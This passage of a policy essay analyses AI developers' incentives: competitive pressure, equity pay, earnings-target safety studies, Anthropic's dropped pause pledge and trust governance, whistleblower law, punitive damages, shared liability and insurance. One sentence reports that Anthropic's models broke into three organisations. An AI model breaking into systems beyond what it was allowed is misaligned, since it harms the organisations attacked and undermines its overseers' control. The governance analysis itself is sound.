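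Competition affects both how safely developers act and how candidly they report risks. Friedman describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every developer might prefer to slow down, but each expects the others to exploit any pause. He cites Elon Musk, who said he had dragged his feet on AI and robotics until he decided that both would happen with or without him. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns investors that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, NDTV Profit reports. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing as also saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models can help build their successors. A developer that publishes a higher risk estimate than its competitors may look more dangerous than they do, even if the only difference is that it reports its risks more honestly.

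Pay adds to the pressure because many employees of AI developers own shares. Suppose an executive with $100 million of stock can release a model early. If the release adds 5% to the company's value, she gains $5 million. If it also adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance that the shares become worthless, she loses $0.4 million on average. She could favour the release even though she would lose all her stock if the company were ruined, because most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens this motive for them.

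### Earnings targets and workplace injuries

Researchers have tested whether financial pressure reduces safety in industries where accidents are common enough to count. Analysts publish forecasts of a listed company's profit, and the company's share price can fall sharply if it misses one. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent.

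Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared US companies that met or just beat earnings forecasts with companies that missed or comfortably beat them. Companies that only just reach a forecast have often strained to do so. The injury data, from the federal workplace safety regulator, covered 2002 to 2011. The sample was 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces at 868 firms, excluding financial and regulated companies (MEC&F Expert Engineers, *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*, 2017).

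About one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness at firms that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other firms, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. The difference is about 12%, or 5% to 15% after adjusting for other characteristics of the firms. Caskey and Ozel link it to heavier workloads and to unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include training and maintenance. The gap was wider where workers' compensation premiums responded less to a firm's injury claims, which suggests that insurance prices can counteract some of the pressure to meet forecasts.

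The study is observational, so something else could explain part of the gap. A rush of orders, for example, might both lift profit just over the forecast and tire the workforce. The companies also recorded their own injuries. A firm willing to make its profits look better might also leave out some injuries, in which case the true gap would be larger.

Tight finances also seem to affect safety. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in 2016 that injury rates rose with a company's debt and when its cash flow unexpectedly fell, and declined when it received extra cash. Nancy Rose studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found more accidents after less profitable years, mainly at the smaller carriers. Her result is the most relevant here because air crashes are rare and severe.

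*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, particularly when internal oversight is weak or few workers in the industry belong to unions. Their managers also talk about safety more on calls with investors. Outside attention may therefore improve safety overall, even if pressure from analysts harms it at companies that narrowly meet their targets.

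The sizes of these effects can't be applied to AI, since BP's injury rate improved while the risk of a blowout remained. But the effects make it plausible that a developer under financial pressure would cut safety work that investors can't see. Anthropic has had quarterly forecasts to meet since it listed in November 2026, and its only published safety-spending figure covers one week of research computing.

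### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

The pledge Anthropic dropped in February 2026 had covered both training and releasing more dangerous models. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception applies when a pause would hurt the company most.

There is a respectable argument for the change. If only the most cautious developer pauses, its less cautious rivals will build the most capable models, and the world may be no safer. A binding promise to pause can also distort the reports it depends on. If a pause would cost $10 billion in lost sales, the employees who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold are in effect making a $10 billion decision, and their managers have a strong reason to prefer tests with unclear results. Without the promise, the developer loses less money by reporting its findings honestly.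 Anthropic raised its risk rating six months after the change, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it. The drawback is that honest findings then have less effect on what the developer does.

On the day the shares began trading, Amodei appeared to promise a pause again. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. But thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that any slowing of the frontier has to cover the whole industry. The two statements are compatible only if taking "as long as is necessary" never puts Anthropic far behind its competitors. Anthropic has also already abandoned a written policy, which is harder to abandon than a public message.

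### Transparency scores and staff who speak out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 between the last two editions. The average rose in 2024 partly because developers answered the researchers' questions directly and released facts they had not published before. The 2025 edition changed the questions and the companies, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024. Even so, developers did not become steadily more open as their models grew more capable.

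The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies on their safety practices as well as their disclosure. Between December 2024 and December 2025, its reviewers raised Anthropic from C to C+ and OpenAI from D+ to C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential harm. The two indexes moved in different directions because they measure different things, and neither estimates the chance of an accident.

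Employees may be the only people able to disclose what published records leave out. Jan Leike, who helped lead safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Altman acknowledged that the company had more to do. The same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements could strip departing employees of shares they had earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI withdrew the terms after the story appeared.

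California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief directors every quarter. The protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, and it applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer outside that group who noticed a problem would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. Since August 2026, European Union whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

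Legal protection gives limited help to an employee whose wealth is mostly in the company's shares. If she has $5 million of stock and reports a serious danger, she may keep her job and still lose much of that money.

### Evidence that developers act against their short-term interest

Developers have sometimes given up money for safety, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. They have also volunteered bad news. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations, and in August it disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. A company that cared only about appearances could have kept quiet about the classifiers for longer. The disclosure of the break-ins is more ambiguous, because Anthropic found them after OpenAI's similar failure had become public, and someone else might have revealed them first.

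Customers can reward reliability. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that uncertainty about AI risk is a major barrier to adoption by large businesses, and that some suppliers have had to offer unlimited indemnities to maintain sales. More than 1,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Customers this large can ask for test results and switch suppliers if they dislike the results.

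As Trout argues, pressure from customers protects third parties much less than it protects the customers themselves. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't corrupt its records, but has little reason to pay more for one that is less helpful to a bioterrorist.

### Anthropic's trust and founder control

Anthropic has also tried to build resistance to commercial pressure into its corporate structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose. Anthropic has warned that this purpose may lead it to delay or give up business opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

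Anthropic divides control among several groups in its prospectus:

| Who | Power |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| The seven founders, through a single share | 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the other directors |
| Other employees, through a special class of shares | Votes on a few matters only |
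| Public shareholders | One vote a share, but always outvoted if the founders agree |

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to work through the directors it elects. If fewer than three founders remain in their group for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' share and the employees' special shares disappear.

This structure should make it easier to delay a product or publish an embarrassing report, since shareholders who disliked the decision could not replace the board. Anthropic still faces pressure from rivals, and it has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to suppliers.

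Critics doubt that the trust could stand up to the founders. thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a sound governance body but not one devoted to AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Outsiders can't read the trust's founding agreement, but loops (2026), describing the arrangements before the listing in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, presumed that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

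The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders must trust the founders to do the right thing. Giving shareholders little power doesn't always improve safety. The Straits Times points to Meta, which spent years resisting activist shareholders over child safety and agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle such concerns.

OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows how such a structure can fail. Its board, which had no duty to make profits, dismissed Altman but reinstated him five days later after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees who held valuable equity. Anthropic's trust has never faced a comparable test in public, so it is hard to tell from its formal powers whether it would overrule the founders when billions of dollars were at stake.

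### Punitive damages for harms nobody could pay for

In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way for courts to charge a company for the risk of a disaster it would never pay for. When a smaller accident leads to an ordinary lawsuit, the court would add punitive damages if the developer had also run a risk of harm too large to insure.

The smaller firm in the example could not pay $870 billion of the $1,000 billion harm. With a 0.5% chance of that harm each year, it ignores an expected cost of $4.35 billion a year. If the same weakness caused one minor accident every two years on average, a court could add $8.7 billion in punitive damages to each award. The firm would then face an expected cost of $5 billion a year, equal to the cost it imposes on society. If the precaution reduced the punitive awards in line with the risk, that cost would fall to $1 billion. The firm would spend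 the $2 billion on the precaution because doing so would save it $4 billion.

This works only if minor accidents happen first and share a cause with the disaster. The court would also need to know the disaster's probability, which nobody knows. If it could only place the yearly chance between 0.05% and 5%, the right award could be anywhere from $0.87 billion to $87 billion. US constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be valid, and an $8.7 billion award for a $100 million accident would be 87 times. Such awards would also give lawyers another reason to keep probability estimates out of company memos.

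An older use of punitive damages is to make up for wrongdoers who escape liability. If courts hold the larger firm liable only one time in five, multiplying its damages by five would in principle restore its incentive. But that would raise the damages from $1,000 billion to $5,000 billion, and the firm can lose only $1,500 billion. With the multiplier, taking the precaution would save the firm an expected 20% × 0.4% × $1,500 billion = $1.2 billion, up from $0.8 billion but still less than the precaution costs.

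### Making developers liable for one another

Friedman proposes requiring the other developers to pay whatever the one at fault cannot. He borrows the idea from the funds US insurers use to cover a failed competitor's customers. If five firms could each pay $130 billion, victims could draw on up to $650 billion instead of $130 billion.

The precaution would then save the five firms a total of 0.4% × $650 billion = $2.6 billion a year, which is more than it costs. The firm that has to take it would still save only $0.52 billion, but the other four would together save $2.08 billion, so they have a reason to press for it or even pay for it. Friedman expects the firms to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on audits, with an exemption from competition law if they need one. But if two of the four declined to contribute, the remaining two and the first firm would together save only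 $1.56 billion, which would not cover the cost.

Developers might grow careless if others shared the bill for their failures, so Friedman would make the firm at fault exhaust its own money first. He concedes that bankrupting a developer might be unwise if it was close to a safety breakthrough. His formula for dividing the bill is a more practical problem. It might use computing power, model size and revenue, which mostly measure a developer's size, so a developer that spent $2 billion on safety would owe no less. Using developers' own risk ratings would be worse, because each would save money by reporting a low rating.

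Sharing also doesn't make wrongdoers less likely to escape liability. If courts held developers liable one time in five, the group's saving would fall to $0.52 billion, and its members would have little reason to monitor each other.

### Insurers as private regulators

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring judgment-proof firms to buy insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. In the example, an insurer offering full cover at a fair price would charge $1 billion a year instead of $5 billion if it could verify that the firm had taken the precaution, so the firm would take it. An insurer that couldn't verify this would charge the same premium either way, so the firm would save nothing by taking the precaution, compared with $0.52 billion if it were uninsured.

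Economists call this weakening of care moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers do enough to outweigh it when two conditions are met. First, insurance must have an existing problem to correct, such as firms that can't pay for their accidents, a race for market share, an expected government rescue or overconfident founders. He finds several of these in frontier AI. Second, insurers must be able to change their customers' behavior by inspecting them, setting each one's premium separately, making them bear part of every loss, or refusing cover.

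Whether insurers manage this depends on the customers, the type of risk, the type of insurer and the competition between insurers. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so an insurer could afford to study each one closely. But the risks are new and the models change every few months, which makes inspection and pricing harder. Competition can also be harmful. Sceptics of regulation by insurance have documented insurers that charged too little to win business, and others that encouraged customers to comply only superficially or hide information.

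Trout therefore recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. He doesn't expect the mutual to form without government intervention. He would bar developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it, because no outsider would check the developer's work. He thinks a broad requirement with low coverage limits would be worse than a narrow one.

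Private insurers could realistically offer only limited cover, which supports his emphasis on inspection over price. Suppose the smaller firm had to buy $30 billion of cover on top of its own $130 billion. The precaution would reduce the fair premium by only 0.4% × $30 billion = $0.12 billion. With the firm's own saving, the total would be $0.64 billion, less than a third of the precaution's cost. A discount that small would not persuade the firm to take the precaution, but an insurer's refusal to cover it might, if the law forbade it to operate uninsured. The insurer would gain $0.12 billion from the precaution without paying the $2 billion, so it could insist on it unless the developer could switch to a more lenient competitor. Having a single insurer would prevent that, but if the insurer were a mutual owned by five developers, its owners would all want cheaper safety rules, and a government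 would probably have to supervise it.

Insurance could also change what a developer is willing to record. An insurer can usually refuse a claim if the customer misled it about the risk, so an insured developer would have a reason to give the insurer accurate test results and incident records. It would still have reasons to keep the same documents from investors and anyone who might sue.
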